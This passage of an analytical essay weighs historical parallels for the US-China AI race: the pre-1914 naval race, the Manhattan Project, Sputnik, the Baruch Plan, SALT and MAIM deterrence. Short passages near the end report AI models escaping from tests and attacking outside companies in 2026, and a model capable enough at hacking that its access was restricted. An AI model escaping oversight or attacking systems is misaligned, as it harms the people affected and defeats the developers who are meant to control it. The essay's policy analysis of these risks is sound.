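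"Little" is probably too strong for AI, where American chip restrictions have reportedly slowed some Chinese models. But controls that work would give Chinese citizens more reason to feel contained, so the danger Westad describes exists whether or not the controls work. A bigger problem is that the book barely covers the chip industry. According to Domino Theory's *Are the U.S. and China Living in 1914?*, the word "chip" does not appear in it, and it mentions semiconductors only once, in a passage on South Korea. Taiwan, which Westad considers the most dangerous flashpoint, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so both powers have a reason to care about the island that no power had to care about Bosnia.

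### The Anglo-German naval race

The great technology race of the period was over battleships, among the most complex machines of their time. Britain imported much of its food and kept a small army, so it relied on its navy to protect its food supply and prevent invasion. From 1889 its policy, the "two-power standard", was to keep a fleet at least as strong as the next two combined. Germany had the strongest army in Europe and needed a large fleet much less.

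In 1898 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, persuaded parliament to pass a law for a fleet of 19 battleships. A second law in 1900 doubled the number to 38. The laws fixed the size of the fleet and the age at which the navy would replace each ship, which made it hard for later parliaments to cut the programme.

Under Tirpitz's "risk theory", Germany needed only enough ships to damage the larger Royal Navy so badly in battle that Britain would be exposed to France and Russia. The British would then avoid war with Germany and make concessions overseas. The theory assumed that Britain would stay on bad terms with France and Russia, keep its fleet scattered around the world and not outbuild Germany. Instead, Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, brought battleships home and built more of them.

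In February 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*. It carried ten 12-inch guns, while most earlier battleships had four, and its steam turbines let it reach 21 knots, about three knots faster than older battleships. It made all of them second-rate, including the dozens that gave Britain its lead. Germany still had less money for shipbuilding, but it started only a few ships behind in the new class.

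Critics accused Admiral John Fisher, who had championed the design, of throwing away Britain's advantage. His defenders replied that Britain was about to lose it anyway, since the United States had approved similar ships and Japan had begun one. Moving first gained Britain time. Its shipyard had *Dreadnought* ready for trials in about a year, and Germany did not start its first equivalent until July 1907. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, which links the Baltic to the North Sea, and finished only in June 1914. Fisher's defenders have the better case, because Britain could not have stopped other navies from building such ships. A leading AI company faces a similar choice when it finds a method that would make existing models obsolete, including its own, and expects rivals to find it soon.

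In 1908 Germany amended its law to start building four dreadnoughts a year until 1911. British officials then heard that German yards were collecting guns and materials ahead of schedule. In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the navy minister, told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Opposition leader Arthur Balfour thought it could have more than 20. The Admiralty wanted six new ships that year, and ministers trying to save money offered four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government ordered eight.

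By the spring of 1912, Germany had nine dreadnoughts. Tirpitz had placed some contracts early, partly to keep prices down, and the British had mistaken early orders for early completion. The foreign secretary, Edward Grey, had suggested that naval attachés visit each other's shipyards to count hulls, but the two governments never agreed on terms. Some of the warnings had come from Herbert Mulliner, who ran a British armaments firm. He was right that Krupp, the German arms maker, had expanded its works, but his firm wanted orders, which gave him a reason to make the threat sound large. Pearson criticizes Westad for not asking who profited from the dreadnought programme, and the 1909 scare supports that criticism.

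| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service, spring 1912 | 15 | 9 |
| The same, August 1914 | 29 | about 17 |
| Naval spending, 1908–09 | about £32 million | about £17 million |
| Naval spending, 1913–14 | about £49 million | about £23 million |

Battlecruisers were similar to battleships in size and gun power but gave up armour for speed. The Claremont Review of Books quotes Westad's own figures for 1914 as 45 British battleships and 26 German. The totals depend on which ships are included, but both counts give Britain a lead of about 1.7 to one.

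Britain could also raise the money more easily. Its Liberal government taxed high incomes and land to pay for ships and old-age pensions. The German central government had few direct taxes of its own, and a fight over new ones helped bring down Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow in 1909.

In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to look for a settlement. Britain wanted Germany to drop or reduce a new naval expansion, and Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany became involved in a continental war. Britain would promise only not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because full neutrality might have left France to face Germany alone. Tirpitz and the Kaiser would not give up much of the expansion for that, and the talks failed. Each side had asked for something the other thought essential to its safety, so a better formula for counting ships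 would not have solved the problem.

The naval race eased anyway. In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that Britain would keep a 60 percent lead over Germany in dreadnoughts and start building two ships for every extra one Germany built. Early in 1913 Tirpitz indicated that he could accept a ratio close to this. By then German leaders were more worried about the French and Russian armies. German naval spending fell from more than half of army spending in 1911 to about a third in 1913, when the German parliament voted to add more than 130,000 men to the army. British battleships were visiting the Kiel regatta on 28 June 1914 when news came that a Bosnian Serb had shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo.

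### Whether the naval race caused the war

Historians who think the naval race mattered a great deal point to its effect on Britain's choices. Paul Kennedy, in *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980), traced the hostility to Germany's economic growth and its expansion into areas of long-standing British interest, above all at sea. Volker Berghahn, in *Germany and the Approach of War in 1914* (1973), argued that Tirpitz's programme isolated Germany, drained its finances and, when it failed, made its leaders more willing to seek a way out through a land war.

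Other historians think the German fleet mattered less. In *The Pity of War* (1998), Niall Ferguson argued that Britain had already won the naval race and knew it. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), argued that Britain came to terms with France and Russia mainly to protect its empire, not because it feared German battleships. David Stevenson, in *Armaments and the Coming of War* (1996), paid more attention to the race between armies after 1910, which shortened mobilization times and made Germany fear Russia's future strength.

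The order of events supports this second group's account of why the war began. The naval race had cooled by 1913, and the decisions of July 1914 were about Serbia, Russian mobilization and the German plan to attack France. But the race had helped to determine which side Britain would take. In 1912 Britain moved battleships from the Mediterranean to face Germany, and France moved its own to the Mediterranean, which left the French Channel coast exposed. On 2 August 1914 the British cabinet promised to defend that coast against the German fleet, before the invasion of Belgium united most ministers behind war. A technology race can therefore make a war larger even after one side has won the race, because the alliances and naval deployments it produced are still in place.

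For AI, this suggests watching how governments respond to a race as well as who is ahead. Export controls or promises to allies prompted by the American lead in AI models could outlast that lead and still matter in a crisis over Taiwan.

### Objections to the parallel

Nuclear weapons are the most obvious difference from 1914. Westad replies that people thought earlier weapons had made war impossible too, and cites Alfred Nobel, who expected dynamite to end war. Jan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, argued in 1898 that modern firepower would turn a great-power war into a ruinous stalemate. He was largely right, and the governments fought anyway. But most generals in 1914 did not believe Bloch and expected a quick victory. No informed leader today could expect one in an all-out war with a country able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The remaining risk is a war, perhaps over Taiwan, that both sides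 expect to keep limited. Pearson thinks that Westad is right about nuclear deterrence but that he says too little about the expired arms treaties and growing Chinese arsenal that could weaken it.

Another objection is that Europe in 1914 had five or six great powers, while frontier AI has two leading countries. This weakens the general analogy between AI and prewar Europe more than the comparison with the naval race, which was also mainly between two countries. Other states still affected that race. In 1909, Austrian and Italian plans for dreadnoughts gave the British government grounds to confirm four of its eight planned ships. The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines have more influence over AI than any outside state had over British or German shipyards.

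Reviewers have also criticised the comparison itself. Kritik Bakis' *Are We Back to 1914?* (2026) calls it "muddled" and says Westad keeps qualifying it. For example, he likens the American alliances to Britain's ties with France and Russia, then concedes that NATO is much better established. The Lowy Institute's reviewer defends Westad, saying he offers "parallels, not comparisons" and does not claim to have found laws of history. This is a fair defence of the book as a warning, but it also means that a government would need evidence beyond the parallels to estimate the danger or choose between policies.

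Pearson and Slezkine both discuss recent wars, which have stayed regional. China and Russia kept out of the American and Israeli war on Iran, and the war in Ukraine has remained largely within that country's borders. Westad replied to Slezkine that the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 also looked regional until a later crisis drew in the great powers. The Balkan precedent shows that containment can fail suddenly. But if a war that spreads supports the analogy, and a war that stays contained is treated as a prelude to a wider one, then no regional war could count against the analogy.

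### Multipolar systems that mostly kept the peace

After defeating Napoleon in 1815, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia began to settle disputes at joint conferences, and soon admitted France. This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, depended on the expectation that no power would change borders alone or humiliate another. No two of the five powers fought each other until 1854, when Britain and France joined the Crimean War against Russia. When Belgium revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, the five powers met in London, persuaded France to withdraw the troops it had sent in, and by 1839 had jointly guaranteed Belgian neutrality, which Germany violated in 1914.

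The National Interest's *Are China and America Doomed to Relive the Horrors of World War* attributes the peace to a balance of power that governments accepted as legitimate and could adjust. German unification made adjustment harder by replacing a cluster of smaller states with one very strong one. In *Arne Westad on 'The Coming Storm'* (Feinberg, Westad and Patja, 2026), Michael Feinberg objects that the Concert did not prevent the revolutions of 1848 or the wars of German unification, and only postponed trouble. Westad accepts this and says a long postponement is the best anyone can hope for now, provided the order leaves room for economic and social change.

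The Concert often failed to meet that condition. In the 1820s, Austria sent armies to crush revolts in Italy, and France did the same in Spain. The rulers cooperated partly because they feared revolution at home as much as they feared one another. The United States and China would have a similar motive to cooperate on AI only if both governments came to see the technology itself as a serious threat to them.

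Amitav Acharya, in Foreign Policy's *Pharaohs, Maharajas, and the Making of a Multipolar World*, thinks Western scholars expect multipolarity to be unstable because they study so little besides Europe. His main counterexample is the Near East in the fourteenth century BC, when the leading powers were Egypt, Hatti (the Hittite empire in Anatolia), Mitanni, Assyria and Babylon. About 350 letters found at Amarna in Egypt show that their kings called each other brother, exchanged envoys and gifts, and insisted on equal treatment. The king of Assyria complained that the gold he had received from Egypt would not even pay his messengers for the journey. Acharya argues that regular contact and reciprocity kept these powers from fighting one another, with rare exceptions, for around 200 years. In 1259 BC Egypt and Hatti agreed a treaty that included non-aggression, mutual defence and the return of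 fugitives.

The exceptions were larger than this suggests. Around the time of the letters, the Hittites sacked Mitanni's capital and reduced Mitanni, one of the five great powers, to a dependency. Egypt and Hatti made their treaty about fifteen years after fighting a major battle at Kadesh, in Syria. The Amarna system is good evidence that rivals can keep talking for generations without a dominant power forcing them to, but weaker evidence that talking will save a declining power.

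Acharya's other case is the Indian Ocean before European conquest, where port cities managed a large, open trade without a dominant navy. In fifteenth-century Malacca, on the Malay coast, merchants of any nationality could trade if they paid a customs duty of 4 to 6 percent. A maritime code set out captains' powers and compensation for collisions, and representatives of the foreign communities settled disputes. China sent large fleets through the region early in that century but did not try to build an empire there. Acharya argues that this trade was peaceful because there were shared rules and because large states showed restraint and left the sea open.

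That restraint ended when new powers arrived with heavily armed ships. Portugal captured Malacca in 1511 and tried to impose a monopoly, and the Dutch later did the same in the islands to the east. In the early seventeenth century they barred merchants from Makassar, a port on Sulawesi, from buying spices in the Maluku Islands. Makassar's sultan replied that God had given the sea to everyone in common. The Dutch later seized his main fortress.

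## The view that today resembles the nuclear Cold War

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts the comparison that Westad rejects. He calls the rivalry between the United States and China "Cold War II" and wants the two governments to negotiate limits on AI. Others accept the comparison but conclude that the United States should race ahead and win. They mostly cite 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, and 1957, when Sputnik spurred it to catch up in space. Supporters of limits mostly cite the failed arms control talks of 1946 and the treaties of 1968 and 1972.

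Nearly all of this argument is about AI. Biotechnology has its own Cold War treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, so people who want to limit its military use need the nuclear comparison less.

### The Manhattan Project

In August 1942 the US Army set up the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which it wrongly believed was close to having one. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices, and employed some 125,000 people at its peak. Nobody knew the best way to make material for a bomb, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, paid for several methods at once. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium in three different ways, while reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Scientists tested the first bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, less than three years after Groves took over.

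In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at every kind of mental work. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give those companies' orders priority with suppliers. It did not propose a secret army laboratory like the original project's. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes the recommendation as one sign of how common the nuclear comparison has become.

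Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That July, he extended the comparison to include a revival of nuclear power to supply the electricity, according to CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*. In November 2025, President Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, although it mainly gives scientists AI tools and access to government supercomputers.

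The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner gives better reasons for a government project in "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*. He thinks that private companies cannot protect their most powerful models from Chinese spies, and that chief executives should not hold the equivalent of a nuclear button. He expects the leading laboratories to merge under government direction and Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power.

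The Manhattan Project gives only mixed support to the argument about spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a near copy in August 1949. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test. If the army could not keep that design secret in wartime, a government AI project might also fail to protect its models, and a thief would not need a plutonium plant to use them.

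AI companies also need the government's money less than physicists did in 1942. Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that most of the people, patents and investment in AI are in the private sector. Ferguson cites forecasts that the big American technology companies will spend between $4 trillion and $9 trillion on equipment and buildings over five years, at least a hundred times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. The government could still help with electricity, permits and counter-espionage without running the research.

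The history after 1945 is a bigger problem for advocates of an AI race. The United States won the race to build the atomic bomb but did not gain a decisive advantage. It was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet in that time the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, and President Harry Truman did not want to use them. Advocates can reply that very advanced AI would be more useful than a dozen bombs, but that argument relies on a forecast about AI instead of the nuclear precedent.

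The Manhattan Project also set a precedent for caution. In 1942 its physicists worried that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The test went ahead only after Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recommends the same discipline for claims that AI could cause a catastrophe. However, nobody has a comparable calculation to show whether an AI system will stay under control.

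### Sputnik

Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms and did little more than send out a radio signal. The rocket that launched it alarmed Americans more, because it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The United States first tried to launch a satellite in December 1957, but the rocket exploded on the pad. An American launch succeeded the next month.

By the end of 1958 the US government had founded the space agency NASA and the military research agency now called DARPA. Congress had also voted about $1 billion for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages. The budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, roughly tripled in a year. President Dwight Eisenhower was calmer than Congress, partly because spy-plane photographs gave him reason to doubt that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles.

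Unlike Groves's programme, this one was mostly public, and much of the money went to teachers, students and researchers whose later discoveries nobody could predict. DARPA, for instance, paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. A government that modelled its AI policy on the response to Sputnik would spend more on universities and training than on a single crash project.

The aftermath of Sputnik also included arms control. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for almost three years. The American government was racing in space while negotiating over nuclear testing, so Sputnik is weak evidence that a government must choose between racing and negotiating.

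### Two Bombs, One Satellite

China's own precedent for winning is "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. The second "bomb" is the missile, because the Chinese words for both contain the same character. According to an article in The National Interest (2025), China is now applying the lessons of the Manhattan Project to AI more than the United States is. Chinese leaders have less need of that American example, however, because they can point to their own programme.

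The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to help China build a bomb, then refused in June 1959 to hand over a sample weapon and withdrew its experts the following year. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the refusal. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched its first satellite in April 1970. Xi Jinping has often cited the programme when calling for self-reliance in technology.

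Many Chinese conclude that a foreign embargo only makes the country try harder. If they are right, American controls on chips will delay China by some years and leave it with a chip industry of its own. But this account overstates China's self-reliance. Before the Soviet experts left, they supplied equipment and helped plan a uranium enrichment plant. Many of the leading Chinese scientists had trained abroad, including Qian Xuesen, who headed the missile programme after the United States deported him in 1955.

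Advanced chips are also harder to produce than nuclear weapons in one respect, because an AI industry needs millions of chips, with few defects and at a price companies can pay. A few working bombs were enough to make China a nuclear power, whatever each one cost. Political will can therefore make up for high costs more easily in a weapons program than in chipmaking.

### Ferguson's case for détente

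Ferguson compares the present with the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His main evidence is Mythos, a model that Anthropic found so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organizations. Mythos discovered a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic estimated that others would match the model within six to eighteen months. Ferguson argues that until they do, Xi has good reason to fear an American cyberattack.

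Ferguson thinks Xi might react by taking control of Taiwan and its chip factories. China could do this without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and leaving the United States to decide whether to resist. Ferguson expects this "Taiwan Semiconductor Crisis" to come sooner than most experts assume and to be as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He probably overrates what China would gain, because the factories depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. But China could still deny the United States the chips they make.

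To avoid such a crisis, Ferguson wants a return to *détente*, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1970s. The two governments would use their joint lead in AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, much as the nuclear powers tried to do with the bomb. The AI companies would sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He adds that the United States cannot afford an endless race. It has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, and it used up many of its munitions in the war with Iran.

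Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same lead. In a May 2026 statement quoted by Ferguson, the company urged the United States to tighten export controls and "lock in a 12-24 month lead". *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (Kluth, 2026) reports that by September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking rivals to slow down together. The two positions are compatible, since a country with a safe lead can slow down without being overtaken. Kluth explains that China would be unlikely to join in because, as long as it is slightly behind, slowing down would look like losing.

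This is also the weak point in Ferguson's plan. He admits that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up in missiles. He says China should talk sooner because being behind leaves it open to an American attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and open to attack in 1946, when it refused an agreement offered by the United States. If the present resembles the years of the American monopoly, China is likely to refuse too.

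### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, two senior American officials, published a scheme for controlling atomic energy. Much of it was the work of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the scientists at Los Alamos. The committee doubted that inspectors could police separate national industries, so it proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every plant able to make material for a bomb. If a government seized one of these plants, other countries would know at once what it intended.

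Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June. Baruch added that punishment must be certain for any state that broke the rules, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs in the last stage, once the system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later, proposing that all countries ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months. The dispute was largely about who would take a risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would disarm without a good way to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb. Soviet officials also saw inspection as spying and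 expected to be in the minority on the new authority.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union then blocked it in the Security Council. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, so he might have refused any plan that required him to stop.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe looked for lessons for AI in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that radical plans can win wide support when people fear a new technology, but the support may be shallow or cynical. Some American officials backed the Baruch Plan because they expected the Soviet Union to reject it and take the blame. If a government publicly voted for international control of AI, that would therefore be weak evidence that it was ready to accept what that control would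 require.

Zaidi and Dafoe also found that secrecy can do harm. Groves believed that the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he thought it had little good uranium. Many scientists expected it to take about five, but secrecy left few people with the information to challenge him. A government that overestimates its lead will ask for too much in negotiations, as the United States may have done. Today AI companies hold much of the information that officials would need to judge the American lead.

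Zaidi and Dafoe argue that public opinion helped the cause of cooperation in 1946, although the public was badly informed and easy to manipulate. They think scientists who understand politics can be very useful, and that policy is more likely to come from muddling through than from a grand design. These are sensible warnings, but one failure cannot show whether better tactics would have worked. The problem of who goes first also remains. China would be reluctant to admit inspectors to its data centres while American models were ahead, and the United States would be reluctant to give up its lead before inspections began.

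### How mutual vulnerability made treaties possible

Mutual assured destruction was in place by the late 1960s. It deterred attack through what the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) calls the "near-certainty of devastating retaliation". It also made limits on weapons easier to accept, because building more of them added little.

The US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, published figures that show why. If 400 American one-megaton warheads reached their targets, they would kill about 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry. Another 400 would raise the deaths to 39 percent and add almost nothing to the industrial damage. The number of warheads that could arrive after a first strike is

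*A* = *N* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

where *N* is the number a country starts with, *s* is the share that survives the strike and *d* is the share that the attacker's missile defences stop. With 1,000 warheads, 40 percent survival and no defences, 400 arrive. Defences that stop half of them cut this to 200, and the country needs 2,000 warheads to get back to 400. McNamara feared that defences would therefore set off a larger race in missiles. When he and President Lyndon Johnson said so to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, Kosygin was indignant at the idea that defence could be the problem. Soviet leaders later changed their minds.

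In May 1972 the two governments signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each side defend only two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States had about 1,050 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The Soviet Union had by then overtaken the United States in land-based missiles, which fits Ferguson's account of its reluctance.

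The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied on a different common interest, which was that neither superpower wanted more countries to have the bomb. The Soviet Union particularly feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. The two superpowers submitted identical drafts in 1967. Under the treaty, five states could keep their weapons if they promised to work towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire the bomb in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Ferguson's proposal for Mythos-level models is closer to this treaty than to SALT, because the two leading powers would restrict everyone else more than they restricted each other.

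The treaties could cover only what each side could verify. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws a warning for AI from the talks on a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three. That August they banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance, but did not ban underground tests. SALT limited launchers because satellites could photograph missile silos, which each side promised not to hide. Satellites could not count the warheads inside a missile. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, and their warhead totals more than doubled during the 1970s.

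An AI treaty could fail in the same way. Satellites can find large data centres, but they can't detect a training method that gets more from the same chips. A limit on data centres would encourage both countries to work harder on such methods. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) recommends preparing the technical work even while an agreement seems unlikely, and warns against planning only for the worst case. The history of the test ban supports preparing early. American spending on seismology from 1959 helped scientists tell underground tests from earthquakes, which made later limits on those tests easier to check.

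The treaties also depended on a rivalry that both sides expected to continue. Kluth describes the Cold War as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would do best by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. If they play many rounds, each can punish cheating later, so cooperation can last. A country that gained a decisive advantage through AI would not have to fear punishment in a later round. Kluth therefore thinks today's AI race is closer to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

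Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts such comparisons because people already know that the Cold War ended without a nuclear war, which makes the treaties look like a reliable method. People in 1962 did not know it would end that way, and one peaceful ending is weak evidence of how likely that ending was.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) on the threat of sabotage against any state that tries to dominate the world through *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at almost all mental work. They therefore criticize the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI, which they think China would notice and try to stop.

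| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What is under threat | Cities and their people | Data centres, training runs and chip supplies |
| When the threatened attack comes | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival's AI project succeeds |
| What a state must be able to observe | An attack and who launched it | A rival's progress towards superintelligence |
| What makes the threat credible | Weapons that survive a first strike | AI projects that are easy to damage, and rivals with a strong motive |
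| What would weaken it | Missile defences, or a strike that destroys the other side's weapons | Hidden or heavily protected data centres, or a sudden breakthrough |

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to several critics of these premises. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that any state could gain a decisive advantage, since American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a lead of months could become overwhelming once AI systems do all the research needed to build better ones, a process they call *recursion*. They support this partly with statements by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, whose companies benefit when investors believe it. But their argument requires only that governments fear recursion, whether or not it would work. Some of the critics expect that governments will not take the danger seriously enough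 to act, in which case the argument would fail.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that sabotage may not be much of a threat. A state that stops its project loses it, and a state that carries on and suffers sabotage loses it too, so it may as well try. A simple calculation shows how serious this objection is. Let *V* be the value of success, *c* the cost of the attempt, *q* the chance that rivals stop it and *L* any further harm they do. An attempt is worth making if

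(1 − *q*)*V* − *c* − *qL* > 0

Suppose success is worth 20 and the attempt costs 1. If rivals destroy only the project, *L* is zero, and they must succeed more than 95 percent of the time to make the expected payoff negative. If they also inflict a further loss of 20, a success rate of 48 percent is enough. In nuclear deterrence, the harm is so great that even a small chance of retaliation can deter.

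Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals would escalate step by step, which would show their resolve and force the racing state to spend heavily on protection. They add that MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a project down or steered it away from the riskiest methods. That is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time. But rivals would have to threaten more than the project to deter a determined state, and each further step would bring them closer to war.

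Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja cite as a parallel, supports the more modest claim. In 2009 and 2010 a computer worm, which experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Iran later installed many more, and the two countries eventually bombed its nuclear sites. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both do. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964, before its first test, but decided against it. That decision shows that a superpower may let a rival gain a capability it fears, although the case is not a close match, since nobody expected a Chinese bomb to give China control of the world.

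States would also have to see what their rivals were doing. Rehman and colleagues warn that poor intelligence could lead to an attack on a project that was not dangerous, and Jason Ross Arnold fears that sudden advances could take governments by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja say this is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, but deterrence cannot work until someone solves the problem. Foreign spies would often know less than the developer, and even the developer may not know what its models have done. Daalder recounts in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Anthropic checked its logs in the summer of 2026, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI, and only then discovered that its own models had escaped from tests and attacked outside companies.

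Another dispute is over when sabotage would begin. David Abecassis thinks recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts expect it to take months or years. They propose recursion as the line a state must not cross, and argue that the line need not be exact. The United States has hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without saying what would count as one, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. But no rival has been at war with the United States either, and American officials say Chinese hackers have already broken into networks that run power and water. Vague threats may discourage an obvious attack, but they are less suited to recursion, which could arrive gradually as AI systems take over more of the research.

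Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals feel helpless. Under the ABM Treaty, each side similarly left its cities open to attack to reassure the other. Aschenbrenner wants the government to do nearly the opposite and close off American laboratories to Chinese spies. A rival could still cut the power to a data centre that had some protection against theft, but a secure, secret project would remove most of the vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

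### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

Private companies own frontier AI, whereas governments have owned every nuclear weapon. Gibbons compares the heads of these companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Altman and Amodei can each decide to release a model that other people may later use to harm millions. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Because companies own the technology, a president could not start an AI project the way Franklin Roosevelt started the Manhattan Project. The government would first have to buy, hire or take over existing companies. Nor could a government limit AI simply by giving orders to its own laboratories, as it could with bombs. Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, concludes that governments should control these companies. His argument requires only that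 AI be about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, so it can apply even though AI is privately owned.

Unlike nuclear powers, AI developers also release their products to the public. Gibbons stresses that the harm from AI may come long after the release, through people the developer has never met. An agreement between Washington and Beijing to keep dangerous AI to themselves might therefore not stop it from spreading, because they cannot recall published weights. Ferguson allows for this by asking companies to stop releasing their most advanced models. His plan would have to include Chinese companies and their open models, and those companies would lose much of their influence abroad.

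Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject an "IAEA for AI", which Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have supported. The IAEA can measure the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, and treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no ingredient that suppliers can withhold as effectively. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs. Even an inspector who had counted every chip in a data centre would not know where copies of the finished models were.

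This means we cannot assume that inspectors could guarantee that no one had a dangerous model. Horowitz and Kahn are less convincing about chips, which were still scarce in China more than a year after they wrote. Inspectors might therefore be able to check a limited agreement on large data centres, even if they could not check a complete ban. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards for particular uses, like those set by the agencies that regulate medicines and civil aviation. Such agencies are good at keeping ordinary products safe, but they do not try to stop two rival governments from building a weapon.

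Horowitz and Kahn also point out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI becomes useful by degrees. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could define nuclear states as those that had exploded a device before 1967, but no such test would separate countries with advanced AI from the rest. The nuclear precedent therefore doesn't show that a treaty could divide the world into countries with AI and countries without it. The difference also weakens the case for capping AI as SALT capped nuclear arms. An extra 400 warheads added little to either superpower's security, whereas a somewhat better AI model can help its owner's economy and army straight away, so a country would give up more by accepting a cap on AI.

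Hendrycks's critics accept that superintelligence might be an exception and give whoever builds it first a lasting advantage, but they call the idea unproven. MAIM depends on that exception, so much of the disagreement is about whether superintelligence will arrive and how suddenly, which nuclear history cannot settle.

The atomic bomb had also shown everyone what it could do before governments met to control it. A Foreign Affairs article, summarized by the Romanian news site Digi24 in *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA* (2026), notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. The escapes of AI models in 2026 worried officials but did no large-scale damage, and most people never noticed them. AI has therefore not yet caused a shock like the one that helped the Baruch Plan get a hearing.

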